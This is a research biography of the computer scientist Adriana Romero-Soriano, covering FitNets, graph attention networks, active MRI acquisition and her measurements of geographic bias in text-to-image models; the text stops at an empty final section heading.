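# Adriana Romero-Soriano: a research biography, from deep learning methods to responsible image generation

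## Who is Adriana Romero-Soriano, and how has her career run?

Adriana Romero-Soriano is a computer scientist in Montreal who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. She is a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory. CIFAR's *Adriana Romero-Soriano* also lists her as an adjunct professor at McGill University, a core industry member of the research institute Mila and the holder of a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. Her early work was on ways to train neural networks, and much of what followed applied them to medical data. Since the early 2020s she has mostly studied whether image generators depict all parts of the world equally well and whether their output can be used to train other systems.

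Most of her papers up to about 2020 are under the shorter name Adriana Romero. Apart from her doctoral thesis, they are joint work, so it is hard to separate her opinions from her colleagues'. Her most frequent co-author is Michal Drozdzal, also at Meta, who worked on nine of the thirteen papers listed in Meta AI's profile, *Adriana Romero Soriano*.

### Barcelona and Mila

Romero-Soriano earned a master's degree in artificial intelligence at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Barcelona, where Carlo Gatta supervised her. In their first papers together, from 2011 and 2012, they worked on X-ray images of the heart, tracing blood vessels, locating the edge of the diaphragm and reconstructing the 3D shape of the coronary arteries from a single X-ray.

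The thesis is about neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple calculating units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the final output matches a set of examples. A "deep" network has many layers, which let it build complex patterns out of simple ones, but very deep networks were hard to train in the early 2010s. *Assisting the training of deep neural networks with applications to computer vision* (Romero, 2015) took two approaches to this problem.

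Her first approach was an algorithm that finds structure in unlabeled images by enforcing sparsity, meaning that only a few units respond to any one input. It had no settings to tune by hand. Because it needs no labels, it suits fields where they are scarce, such as satellite and aerial imagery. In 2015 she, Gatta and two colleagues came first in one track of an international contest on combining aerial photographs with laser height measurements.

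In her thesis abstract, though, Romero-Soriano acknowledges that industry's recent successes had come from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. The networks that did best were also very large, and were too slow or needed too much memory for many applications. So in the other half of the thesis, she trains networks that are deep but thin, with few units in each layer, by giving them hints about what their middle layers should compute. This is the method of the FitNets paper, which she wrote with Gatta, Yoshua Bengio and others. She presented it at Bengio's laboratory at the University of Montreal in January 2015 and defended her thesis on 2 October that year.

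Romero-Soriano spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, according to Mila's *Adriana Romero Soriano*. Bengio is one of the founders of modern deep learning, and Mila grew out of his laboratory. It is one of Canada's three national AI institutes and includes researchers from several universities, among them McGill and the University of Montreal.

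Her work in those years was largely biomedical. Some of it dealt with genetic data, where a study can have far more measurements per patient than patients, so an ordinary network has too many connections to learn from too few people. She also worked on graphs, which are sets of points with links between them, and co-wrote Graph Attention Networks, probably her best-known paper. Another topic was segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel in an image to a category such as road or pedestrian. Two segmentation papers from this period won best paper awards at workshops of CVPR, the main annual conference on computer vision, in 2016 and 2017.

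### FAIR, McGill and the CIFAR chair

Facebook (now Meta) opened the Montreal laboratory of Facebook AI Research (FAIR, now Fundamental AI Research) in September 2017. According to *Expanding Facebook AI Research to Montreal* (LeCun, 2017), FAIR already had more than 100 scientists in Menlo Park, New York and Paris, and the new site would publish its research and release software openly, as the others did. It would focus especially on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and dialogue systems. Romero-Soriano's work on images and medical data fell outside that focus, though the announcement allowed for a wide range of projects.

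She had joined the laboratory by July 2018, when MIDL, a medical imaging conference, introduced her in *Keynote speakers* as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research and an adjunct professor at McGill. She most likely arrived within the laboratory's first ten months, since two years from her thesis defence ended in autumn 2017.

An adjunct professor teaches or supervises at a university while holding a main job elsewhere. The plan for FAIR in Montreal included such dual roles from the start. Joelle Pineau, the laboratory's first head, kept her professorship at McGill, and LeCun announced partnerships with CIFAR, Mila, McGill and the University of Montreal. Facebook also invested in Mila and in Montreal AI research, and Mila put the total at more than seven million US dollars.

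Under this arrangement, Meta employs Romero-Soriano, while McGill and Mila connect her with students. Mila's page on her lists two current doctoral students at McGill. Young researchers also come to Meta. Oscar Mañas, for example, was an intern at FAIR in Montreal in 2023 and a visiting researcher there from 2024, advised both times by Romero-Soriano and Drozdzal. He is a co-author on two of the more recent papers in Meta's list. A company laboratory can offer such visitors computing power that few university groups could afford. Meta also has a stake in the subject because it builds image generators itself, which is relevant when reading her papers on their faults.

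In 2023, Romero-Soriano received public research funding as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. She was one of eight new chairs appointed on 27 April, who brought the total to 126 (Sandusky, 2023, *Canada’s AI leadership strengthened through new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is funded by governments, foundations and private donors, and runs Canada's national AI strategy with the three institutes. Its AI chairs are funded research posts rather than separate jobs, and are meant to draw scientists to Canada and keep those already there. They give university-affiliated researchers long-term money for their own research and for training students. Her McGill post presumably made her eligible.

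Three of the eight belonged to Mila, whose notice listed Romero-Soriano as a core industry member, Derek Nowrouzezahrai, a computer graphics researcher at McGill, as a core academic member, and the health lawyer Catherine Régis as an associate academic member. McGill announced a later round of chairs that included David Meger, a roboticist there who had worked with Romero-Soriano on reconstructing object shapes from sight and touch.

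In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of her employer, Meta, put all the company's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) obtained the memo announcing the change, in which Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight". Wang soon divided the organisation into four teams and kept FAIR as one of them (Outlook Business, *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*). Mila's page on Romero-Soriano lists her at FAIR and in all her Canadian posts.

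### How image generators work, and how researchers judge them

Most of her recent work is on text-to-image models, which generate an image from a written prompt. They learn from very large collections of captioned pictures.

Many of them are latent diffusion models. In training, one network compresses each picture into a much smaller block of numbers, called the latent representation. The training program adds random noise to that block, and a second network learns to estimate the noise so that the program can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from a block of pure noise and removes a little at a time over many steps, guided by the prompt. A last network expands the result into a full-size image. Working on the compressed version greatly reduces the computation needed. The same prompt with different starting noise produces a different picture, so a user can generate a hundred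 different kitchens from one prompt.

Her papers measure, among other things, how different those kitchens are. *DIG In*, which she wrote with Melissa Hall and others, lists three qualities to test when a model generates images of objects from across the world, according to the abstract on Mila's page.

Realism is how closely the generated images resemble real ones. Diversity, or representation diversity, is how much of the variety in real images the model reproduces. Consistency is whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for. A model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose someone asks for houses in West Africa and gets the same realistic image of a mud-brick hut every time. Each image is realistic and consistent with the prompt, but the set lacks diversity because it leaves out apartment blocks, villas and most of the other houses in which West Africans live. A model that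 produced a wide range of lifelike street scenes with no houses would do well on realism and diversity but badly on consistency.

Nobody can compare millions of images by eye, so researchers use a feature extractor, a trained network that turns each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. One simple way to build one is to train a network to recognise objects and use the values from one of its later layers instead of its final answer. A computer can then use these lists to check whether generated pictures lie close to a set of real photographs (realism) and cover the full range of that set (diversity). A related kind of network, trained on pictures and text together, can compare an image with its prompt. All of these measurements depend on the extractor. If it was trained mostly on European and North American photographs, it may not pick up differences that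 a person in Accra would notice at once, and the score won't reflect them.

### Workshops, talks and public statements

Romero-Soriano's goal, according to CIFAR's page, is to give people immersive, interactive ways of creating and reconstructing content "that work for everyone". The 2023 announcements of her chair used the same wording. The phrase "work for everyone" distinguishes this goal from an ordinary description of graphics research. *DIG In* similarly refers to a positive experience of visual content creation "for everyone". An earlier biography at Mila described the social aim more loosely, as building models of the world to improve applications "responsibly".

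She has promoted that aim in public mainly through ReGenAI, a workshop on responsible generative AI at the CVPR conference. CVPR's *ReGenAI* (2024) lists her as the organiser and contact for the first edition. CVPR's *ReGenAI* for the second edition, held in Nashville on 12 June 2025, lists her first among ten organisers, who also included Hall and Drozdzal. Five of the organisers and two of the eight invited speakers worked for Meta. Most of the other speakers came from universities, including Princeton, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

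The stated purpose of ReGenAI is to bring researchers, practitioners and industry together to discuss concerns about generative AI and ways to address them. It covers any generative model that handles visual material, alone or with text, sound or music. The 2025 call for papers covered bias and fairness, privacy and copyright, false content, the environmental impact of training, and the law on training data. Several of its questions were about culture: how models perform in different places, how they affect different cultures, and whether they can contribute to cultural appropriation. The call also covered the promises and dangers of training models on generated data, a subject that had by then become a large part of Romero-Soriano's own research.

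The papers presented were often narrower and more technical. CVF's *ReGenAI* (2024), the published record of the first workshop, includes a method for reducing bias in image generators. CVF's *ReGenAI* (2025) includes one paper on saving energy in training and another on removing toxic material from a dataset of images and text. The emphasis throughout is on harms that existing systems cause or could soon cause. Romero-Soriano has no known interviews or public statements on AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI.

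Earlier, in 2019, she helped run a workshop on the science and engineering of deep learning at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. She has also co-organised workshops on learning from graphs. Negar Rostamzadeh, who co-organised the 2019 workshop, later joined her for ReGenAI.

Her talks closely follow the changes in her research. In 2015 she spoke about FitNets in Montreal and Barcelona. In 2016 and 2017 she spoke mostly about genetics and personalised medicine. In 2018 her main topic became graphs, and the title of a talk that December mentioned MRI scans.

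From 2021 to 2023, nearly all her talks had the same main title, "Seeing the unseen". It referred to how a system often has only part of the information it needs, such as an incomplete scan or a view of an object from one side, and has to work out the rest. Meta's profile describes this as the common ground of her research. The subtitle changed from "inferring unobserved information" in 2021 to "visual content recovery and creation" in 2022, and by August 2023 it was only "visual content creation". Recovering a hidden part of a real scan has a right answer that can be checked by completing the scan, but creating an image from a prompt usually has many, so the question becomes which of them a model produces and which it leaves out.

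In 2024 and early 2025 she usually titled her talks "Generative models as queryable world models". A world model represents or predicts how the world looks and changes, and "queryable" suggests that one can question it, for instance by writing a prompt. By July 2025 she had turned to synthetic data, meaning generated images used to train another model. She spoke in Barcelona that month, and in August at a Responsible AI Day at Google in Montreal, about how results change as the amount of such data grows. None of these titles contains the word "fairness" or "bias", even in the years when she was publishing on both. Diversity does appear in a November 2025 title, as a quality that good synthetic training data should have. Her February 2026 talk, at a winter school of the Indian Statistical Institute, was about using search to make synthetic images more useful for training.

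## What did she contribute to deep learning before her work on fairness?

Before she turned to image generators, Romero-Soriano was first author of FitNets, a method for compressing a large network into a small one. She was also second of six authors on a paper about faster MRI scans and fourth of six on Graph Attention Networks, which has been the most widely used of the three and has drawn the most pointed criticism.

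### FitNets

The best neural networks were large and slow, so in 2014 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed knowledge distillation. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large, already trained "teacher" network, as well as the correct labels. The teacher's outputs are probabilities, which hold more information than a label. If the teacher gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat, 9% a dog and 1% a truck, the student also learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks.

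In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) wanted a student network deeper than its teacher but much thinner, to keep computation low. But distillation stopped working as the student got deeper, so they trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, the front half of the student learns to reproduce the output of the teacher's middle layer, which they call a hint. The teacher's layer is usually wider, so a small add-on network, r, converts the student's output to the right size. Training then reduces this quantity:

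hint loss = ½ ‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

Here x is an image, u(x) is the output of the teacher's middle layer and v(x) is the output of the student's. The second stage starts from the result and trains the whole student by ordinary distillation:

distillation loss = H(y, p) + λ · H(q′, p′)

H is the cross-entropy, a penalty for probabilities that fit their target badly. The first term compares the student's output p with the true label y. The second compares the teacher's softened output q′ with the student's softened output p′. Softening means dividing a network's raw scores by 3 before turning them into probabilities, so that the small probabilities still count. The weight λ falls from 4 to 1 during training, which gradually reduces the teacher's influence.

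The main test was CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly the strengths of its connections.

| Network | Layers | Parameters | Accuracy | Speed relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5 | about 9 million | 90.18% | 1 |
| FitNet 1 | 11 | about 250,000 | 89.01% | 13.4 |
| FitNet 2 | 11 | about 862,000 | 91.06% | 4.6 |
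| FitNet 3 | 13 | about 1.6 million | 91.10% | 1.4 |
| FitNet 4 | 19 | about 2.5 million | 91.61% | 1.5 |

The largest student network was more accurate than its teacher, with just over a quarter of the parameters. The smallest was just over one percentage point less accurate than the teacher and had one thirty-sixth as many parameters.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most of the improvement came from distillation rather than hints. The same thin student had an error rate of 1.9% with ordinary training, 0.65% with distillation and 0.51% with hints added, compared with 0.55% for the teacher. Hints mattered more for training deeper networks. With a limit of 30 million multiplications per image, ordinary training failed beyond five layers and distillation beyond seven, while hints made it possible to train 13. Romero and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of training the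 middle layers on the correct labels, but most of those networks failed to learn, and the best reached only 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

In 2015 other groups made deep networks easier to train by introducing batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, and residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. With these, networks of more than a hundred layers could learn without a teacher. Romero-Soriano's later papers on graphs and MRI used such shortcuts. Matching a teacher's middle layers is now used mainly to compress networks, and researchers usually call it feature distillation.

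### Graph Attention Networks

The networks in FitNets rely on images being regular grids, in which every pixel has the same arrangement of neighbours. A social network or a set of interacting proteins is instead a graph, in which one point, or node, may have two neighbours and another two hundred. A leading method in 2017, the graph convolutional network (GCN), updated each node by mixing in its neighbours' features, using weights determined only by the links. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) made those weights depend on the nodes' features.

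Each node i starts with a list of numbers, hᵢ. One layer of the network updates it in three steps:

eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

h′ᵢ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Whⱼ)

The first line gives neighbour j a score. W is a learned table of numbers that transforms every node's features, and a is a learned list of weights. The symbol ‖ joins two lists end to end. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. The second line turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third takes the weighted average and passes it through a function, σ. A node counts as one of its own neighbours.

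For example, a node A might have two neighbours, B and C, with each node having a single value after the transformation by W: 1 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If both weights in a are 1, each score is the sum of two values, so A's scores are 2 for itself, 4 for B and 3 for C. The second line turns these scores into weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The weighted average is about 2.58, compared with a plain average of 2, because B has the largest weight. In practice, a layer runs several such mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and combines their results.

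Veličković and colleagues tested this on Cora, a set of 2,708 research papers linked by citations. The network had to sort the papers into seven topics after seeing labels for 140 of them. It got 83.0% right, compared with 81.5% for the GCN and 55.1% for a network that ignored the links. On Citeseer, another citation set, it scored 72.5%, compared with 70.9% for an enlarged GCN. On a third set, Pubmed, the two tied at 79.0%.

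The gap was far wider on protein interactions in human tissues, where none of the test graphs had been used in training. The network scored 0.973 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best version of an earlier method, GraphSAGE, scored 0.768. The same network with equal weights for all neighbours scored 0.934, so only a small part of the gain came from attention. The rest came from other parts of the design, probably because the network used every neighbour while GraphSAGE used only a sample.

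The method became the standard "graph attention" in the main software libraries. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* that its attention is much more limited than it looks. Every node ranks the same candidates in the same order, which they call static attention. This happens because, before the LeakyReLU, a score is the sum of one part that depends on node i and another that depends on neighbour j. The first part is the same for all of i's neighbours, so it cannot change their order, and neither can the later steps.

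In the example above, suppose B and C have another neighbour, D, with a value of −5. D's scores are −0.4 for B, −0.6 for C and −2 for itself, which become weights of 0.49, 0.41 and 0.10. The weights for B and C are closer together than they were for A, but B's is still larger. With these settings, B will get more weight than C from any node, and other settings can only reverse the order for all nodes at once.

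Their fix, GATv2, changes the order of operations:

eᵢⱼ = a · LeakyReLU(W[hᵢ ‖ hⱼ])

W now mixes the features of both nodes before the LeakyReLU, so the score no longer splits into separate parts. For instance, the score can depend on the difference between two nodes and be highest for the neighbour most like the node itself. C would then score higher than B for A, which has a value of 1, while B would score higher than C for a node with a value of 4.

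Brody and colleagues built a lookup task to show that this matters. Some nodes hold a letter and a number, others hold only a letter, and the network has to supply the missing numbers by finding the matching letters. With one head, the original method could not fit its training examples. With eight heads, it fitted them but did badly on new ones. GATv2 got everything right with a single head, even with 100 letters to match.

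They designed that task to expose the flaw, and the gains on real data are smaller. GATv2 beat the original on every benchmark they tried, though on one large citation dataset the margin was only 71.87% to 71.59%. It cut the average error in predicting the properties of molecules by 11.5%. GraphSAGE, which has no attention, beat both at predicting missing links. Veličković replied that he and his co-authors had designed the original for the small datasets of 2017, where some nodes may be important to all the others. He agreed that harder benchmarks may need the stronger version. The main libraries now offer GATv2 too.

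### Active MRI acquisition

In her Meta AI profile, Romero-Soriano describes the common thread of her research as "inferring full observations from limited sensory data". FitNets hardly fits that description, and neither does Diet Networks (2017), which reduces the number of parameters a network must learn from genetic data. Inverse Cooking (2019) does fit, since it infers a recipe from a photograph of the finished dish, but her work on MRI fits best.

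An MRI scanner records k-space, a grid of numbers that each give the strength of one pattern of stripes across the whole image. Broad stripes (low frequencies) carry the overall shapes, and fine stripes (high frequencies) carry edges and small details. The inverse Fourier transform adds all the patterns together to make the image. In the common method that these papers simulate, the scanner fills the grid one line at a time, and an examination can take up to an hour. Skipping lines saves time but leaves the image blurred or full of false patterns.

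Most earlier deep learning work fixed in advance which lines to measure and trained a network to repair the image. Zhang, Romero and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Uncertainty in Undersampled MRI Reconstruction with Active Acquisition*, let the system choose the lines during the scan. It works in a loop:

1. A reconstruction network takes the poor image from the lines measured so far and produces a better one, with an estimate of the likely error at each pixel.
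2. A second network, the evaluator, splits that image back into its k-space lines and scores each for how closely it resembles a real measurement.
3. The scanner measures the line with the lowest score, since that is where the reconstruction is probably furthest from the truth.
4. The loop repeats until the estimated error is low enough or no lines remain.

The evaluator learns from complete scans. Its target score for a line is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the reconstructed and true versions of that line's contribution to the image, and γ is 100. The target is 1 for a perfectly reconstructed line and close to 0 for a badly wrong one.

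Zhang and colleagues tested the system without a scanner, using k-space computed from 5,048 stored knee images. The system "measured" a line by copying it from the complete data. The error became very small once the system had about 30% of the measurements. For a given number of lines, the error was lower than when lines were chosen at random or in order from low to high frequency. The estimated error also tracked the real error, so it could be used to decide when to stop measuring. But the two matched less closely when both were high, which is when a radiologist would most need a warning.

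In *Active MR k-space Sampling with Reinforcement Learning*, Pineda, Basu, Romero-Soriano and two co-authors (2020) pointed out that this method ignored how each choice affects later ones. They treated a scan as a series of moves, each rewarded by how much it improved the image. Through trial and error, a network learned to estimate the future reward from measuring each line, and the system chose the line with the highest estimate.

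At 4 to 10 times normal speed, the new method's average error was 3–7% lower than the 2019 evaluator's. Over the whole range of speeds in the same test, the evaluator did no better than picking lines at random with a preference for low frequencies. On an error score where lower is better, the evaluator scored 8.33 and random picking scored 8.24. The new method scored 8.00 when it could adapt to the patient. Surprisingly, it did slightly better, at 7.94, when it received only a count of the lines measured so far and therefore followed the same order for everyone.

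Pineda and colleagues still thought that adapting was worthwhile, and blamed problems in training. Their evidence came from an "oracle", a program that could see the complete scan and always picked the line that would help most at that moment. It beat both versions, and its choices differed widely between patients. This shows that a better order exists for each patient, but a real scanner doesn't have the complete scan, and the oracle doesn't show that anyone could work out that order from the first few lines.

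Bakker, Muckley and colleagues, again with Romero-Soriano, tested adaptation again in a more realistic setting in *On learning adaptive acquisition policies for undersampled multi-coil MRI reconstruction* (2022). Modern scanners use several receiver coils, each most sensitive to a different part of the body. The team trained the choosing network and the reconstruction network together. The system took the central lines of k-space as input and then chose all the others at once. At four times normal speed, it scored 95.63 out of 100 for similarity to the full image, against 95.61 for a learned pattern that was the same for everyone and 95.38 for evenly spaced lines. At eight times normal speed, the scores were 93.26, 91.37 and 91.30.

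The gain at the higher speed is clear, but it did not come from adapting. The best systems responded to the patient at first, then learned to ignore the scan, so each line's chance of selection was the same for every patient. Bakker and colleagues found no sign that overfitting to the training scans was the cause. They also suspected that one reconstruction network struggled with many different patterns of lines, but larger networks didn't restore adaptation. They left open a third possibility, that the reconstruction network already adapts to each scan when it estimates what each coil can detect. Because they had compressed and cropped the data, the result may not hold for full scans.

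In these experiments, learning which lines to measure helped, but adapting the choice to each patient did not. Other researchers are still working on adaptive methods. *Active Sampling for MRI-based Sequential Decision Making* (2025) cites the reinforcement learning version as a notable approach, but chooses measurements to aid diagnosis rather than to produce a good image. *Anatomical Token Uncertainty for Transformer-Guided Active MRI Acquisition* (2026) proposes new rules for picking lines and warns that tying the choice of lines to the reconstruction can make a system unstable, especially at high speeds.

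### fastMRI and the claim of doubled speed

The 2020 and 2022 studies used data from fastMRI, a much larger project. NYU Langone Health and Facebook's AI laboratory set it up in 2018, according to NYU Langone Health's *Artificial Intelligence Reconstructs Missing Data Rapid MRI Scans*. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) presented the project's open dataset and benchmarks. Romero-Soriano was 17th of the paper's 27 authors.

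She says the project doubled the speed of MRI scanning and moved from research into clinical practice. Evidence supports the doubling for knee scans. In a 2020 study of 108 patients, radiologists reached the same diagnoses from fastMRI images as from standard ones, NYU Langone Health reported, but the team had only simulated the faster scans by deleting about three quarters of the data. For *Deep Learning Reconstruction Enables Prospectively Accelerated Clinical Knee MRI* (2023), Patricia Johnson of NYU and her colleagues scanned 170 patients with both the usual protocol and a faster one, and six radiologists reviewed every examination. The faster scans took little more than half the time and were just as good for finding tears and other abnormalities.

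The new protocol was four times as fast as a full scan, and the usual one was twice as fast, according to the introduction to *Patricia Johnson on Deep Learning MRI Aesthetics and Building Confidence*, an interview by the Center for Advanced Imaging Innovation and Research. The project's goal was a scan ten times as fast. Johnson thought such a scan might be good enough for screening, but not for finding a small tear in a knee. She also expected the network to do worse on knees containing metal, because its training data included none.

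The claim about clinical practice is harder to confirm. Johnson said in the same interview that American regulators had approved similar products from scanner makers, but she knew of none in routine use. Such software soon came into routine use. *Impact of Deep Learning Image Reconstruction Methods on MRI Throughput* (2024) covers 7,346 ordinary examinations on ten scanners, five of which had commercial deep learning software. Michael Recht, who heads radiology at NYU, says in AuntMinnie's *AI reconstruction to prove true disrupter to MRI practice* that shoulder examinations that used to take 15 to 20 minutes now take three or four.

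This kind of reconstruction has therefore reached patients, and fastMRI's open data and code may well have helped, but there is no clear evidence that hospitals routinely use the project's own network. The knee trial also didn't depend on active acquisition, the part of the MRI work in which Romero-Soriano had the larger role. It saved time by collecting less data and using a network to fill in the rest.

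## What did her work on fairness measure, and what did it find?

Romero-Soriano and her colleagues first measured whether image recognition works equally well for different groups of people. From 2023 they measured whether text-to-image models show everyday objects as they really look in different parts of the world. Images for Africa and West Asia scored lower on realism and diversity than images for Europe, largely because naming a region in the prompt led the models to produce stereotypes. But the scores depend heavily on which real photographs the images are compared with, and for Africa, using different photographs reversed one of the main results.

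### From one score to several

Her first paper on evaluating image generators dealt with conditional GANs (generative adversarial networks), not fairness. In these models, one network generates images from an input such as a label or caption, while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Researchers scored quality, consistency and diversity separately, and the best model often depended on which score they used. In *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs*, DeVries, Romero and colleagues (2019) proposed a single score instead.

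They started from a standard score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a feature extractor's lists of numbers for the real and the generated images. Each set of lists has an average, μ, and a table, Σ, of how the numbers vary together. With a hat marking the generated set, the distance is:

d² = ‖μ − μ̂‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ̂ − 2(ΣΣ̂)^½)

The first part of the formula grows when the averages differ and the second when the variation differs, so a lower score is better. The formula leaves out the instruction, so a model that drew perfect cats when asked for dogs, and perfect dogs when asked for cats, could still get a perfect score. DeVries and colleagues therefore added a description of the instruction to each image's list and calculated the same distance on the longer lists. In a test with simple shapes, they swapped the instructions for 30% of the images. FID stayed the same, but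 the new score got worse if the instructions specified where the shape should be.

Their own results show that a single combined score can hide low diversity. Of three generators trained on the same photographs, BigGAN had the best combined score (17.0, against 41.7 and 63.7, where lower is better) but the lowest diversity. In her later work on geography, Romero-Soriano and her co-authors measured each quality separately.

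Her work on fairness began with a 2021 comparison of methods for removing bias from neural networks. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 networks, many of them on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. Even digits stood for people who qualify for something, such as a loan, and a blue background marked the disadvantaged group. This let the team control the bias exactly. All the methods became less fair as blue digits became rarer, and fairness fell further when blue backgrounds appeared mostly on odd digits. Real data on income, with age as the protected trait, showed the same pattern.

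Many of these methods are meant to remove information about the group from a network's internal representation. Reddy and colleagues tested this by training a second network to guess the group from that representation. In many cases, networks corrected with these methods held more of this information than ordinary ones. No method was best on every measure of fairness.

### Three tests for feature extractors

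Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, then proposed three standard tests:

- **Harmful labels.** A classifier built on the extractor labels photographs of people. The test counts how often its top five guesses include an animal, such as "ape", or the label "prison".
- **Objects around the world.** The classifier names household objects in DollarStreet. It scores a hit if the right name is among its top five guesses, and the hit rate is an average over households, so a home with many photographs doesn't dominate.
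- **Similar faces.** A program searches a collection for the faces most like a given one. The test measures how many have the same gender as the original, and compares the results by gender and skin tone.

In the second test, hit rates differed by about 0.25 between poorer and richer households and by about 0.20 between Africa and Europe. Of the 63 African households, 37 were in the lowest income group, while none of the 34 European households were, so income probably explains part of the gap between continents.

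An extractor trained on a billion unfiltered Instagram pictures did best on objects for every region and income group. It also did well on faces, though its precision was 95% for lighter-skinned women and for men in both skin-tone groups, and about ten points lower for darker-skinned women. Goyal and colleagues concluded that large, varied training sets make systems fairer. However, Goyal had also led the work on that extractor. Its results on harmful labels were mixed, and the Instagram-trained systems were among the worst on one of the two sets of photographs.

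The team warned that people might mistake a benchmark for a definition of fairness and then try only to improve its few numbers. The datasets were small, and their categories for people were open to dispute. The same warning applies to the later scores for image generators, because a developer could raise them just by imitating the reference photographs.

### How DIG In measured geographic bias

Earlier checks of how image generators depict objects around the world had mostly relied on people looking at the pictures. In *DIG In*, Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023) wanted scores that a computer could calculate for thousands of images. Romero-Soriano was the last author, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher.

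They tested five image generators in May and June 2023. Three were versions of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model: the free versions 1.5 and 2.1, and a paid version of 2.1. The others were GLIDE and a paid model with the same design as DALL-E 2. The main reference dataset was GeoDE, for which residents of six regions photographed objects around them. The team used 180 photographs of each of 27 kinds of object from each region, or about 29,000 in all. They generated matching sets of images using prompts with three levels of detail: the object alone ("car"), the object and region ("car in Africa"), and the object and country ("car in Nigeria").

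To compare the two sets, Hall and colleagues chose InceptionV3, a widely used feature extractor, and treated each image's list of numbers as a point in space. Each real photograph then became the centre of a sphere that reached as far as one of its nearest real neighbours. Two of the scores follow from this:

precision = generated images inside at least one sphere ÷ all generated images

coverage = spheres with at least one generated image inside ÷ all spheres

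Suppose there are ten real photographs of cars, and a model generates ten cars that all resemble the same two of them. Precision is 10/10, because every generated car looks like a real one. Coverage is 2/10, because no generated car resembles the other eight real ones. If five of the generated cars were so garbled that they fell outside every sphere, precision would drop to 5/10, but coverage could stay at 2/10.

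Recall, an older measure of diversity, draws the spheres around the generated images instead. A few bizarre images can have spheres so large that they contain many real photographs, which makes a bad model look diverse. Hall and colleagues chose coverage to avoid this.

For consistency they used CLIPScore, which relies on CLIP, a pair of networks for comparing images with text. If v is CLIP's list of numbers for the image and t its list for the text, then:

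CLIPScore = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The score is higher when the two lists point in closer directions. Hall and colleagues compared each image only with the name of the object, even if the prompt had included a place, so an image of a desert with no car in it should score badly for "car in Africa". They reported the 10th percentile, the score that a tenth of the images fall below, because failures are clearest among the lowest scores.

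### What the scores showed

Scores were similar across regions when the prompt named only the object. When the prompt also named the region, Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to score below Europe and the Americas on both precision and coverage. "Car in Africa" produced almost nothing but boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like places, which are rare in GeoDE. For stoves in West Asia, one model generated round basins full of coal and another generated stoves outdoors.

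Prompts that named a country usually produced more varied images than prompts that named a region. Cars in African countries, for example, included sedans as well as SUVs. But all the models were less consistent when the prompt included a region. The paid version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 often produced a landscape without the requested object, and images of bags in a particular country frequently included its flag.

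Most surprisingly, both forms of version 2.1 tended to score below the older version 1.5 on precision and coverage, although 2.1 was trained on about five billion images and 1.5 on about two billion. Hall and colleagues suspected that extra training on attractive pictures had made the newer model's images less like ordinary scenes. They suggested that progress in image quality had made geographic representation worse. That claim was broad, and the evidence for it came mainly from two versions of one model, which also differed in other ways.

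They also looked for causes in the training data, but a search of 14.8 million captioned images found fewer than 50 captions that mentioned a car or bag together with Africa or Europe. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) have since done a much larger analysis, using a language model to identify countries from place names in captions. Across 20 common subjects in three English-language datasets, the United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images they could place, and all of Africa for 3.8%. Richer countries tended to have more images (a correlation of 0.82).

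Such an imbalance is a likely cause of the bias, but more images may not be enough to fix it. Basu and colleagues found that countries with more images did not always have more varied ones.

### What happens with different photographs?

Hall and colleagues repeated the test with DollarStreet as the reference dataset. Most patterns held, but for Africa, adding the region to the prompt now improved the scores instead of lowering them.

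Only the real photographs used for comparison had changed, so the generated images were just as stereotyped as before. DollarStreet's photographers sought out poor and remote places, so its pictures of Africa look more like the generated ones than GeoDE's do. GeoDE also requires the object to fill at least a quarter of the picture, while DollarStreet sets no minimum and so shows more of the surroundings. A generated car in a wide desert may therefore score lower against GeoDE partly because of how the picture is framed.

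Neither GeoDE nor DollarStreet is a random sample of life in Africa. The scores measure how closely a model's images match a particular set of photographs, and a user has to decide whether that set is the right target. GeoDE suits someone who wants ordinary objects as residents photograph them, while DollarStreet is better for checking whether poor households appear at all.

InceptionV3 may also have a Western bias, because it was trained on ImageNet, which has few pictures from outside the West. It tends to respond more to texture than to shape. Hall and colleagues acknowledged both weaknesses and called for a comparison with human judgement.

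### Do people agree with the scores?

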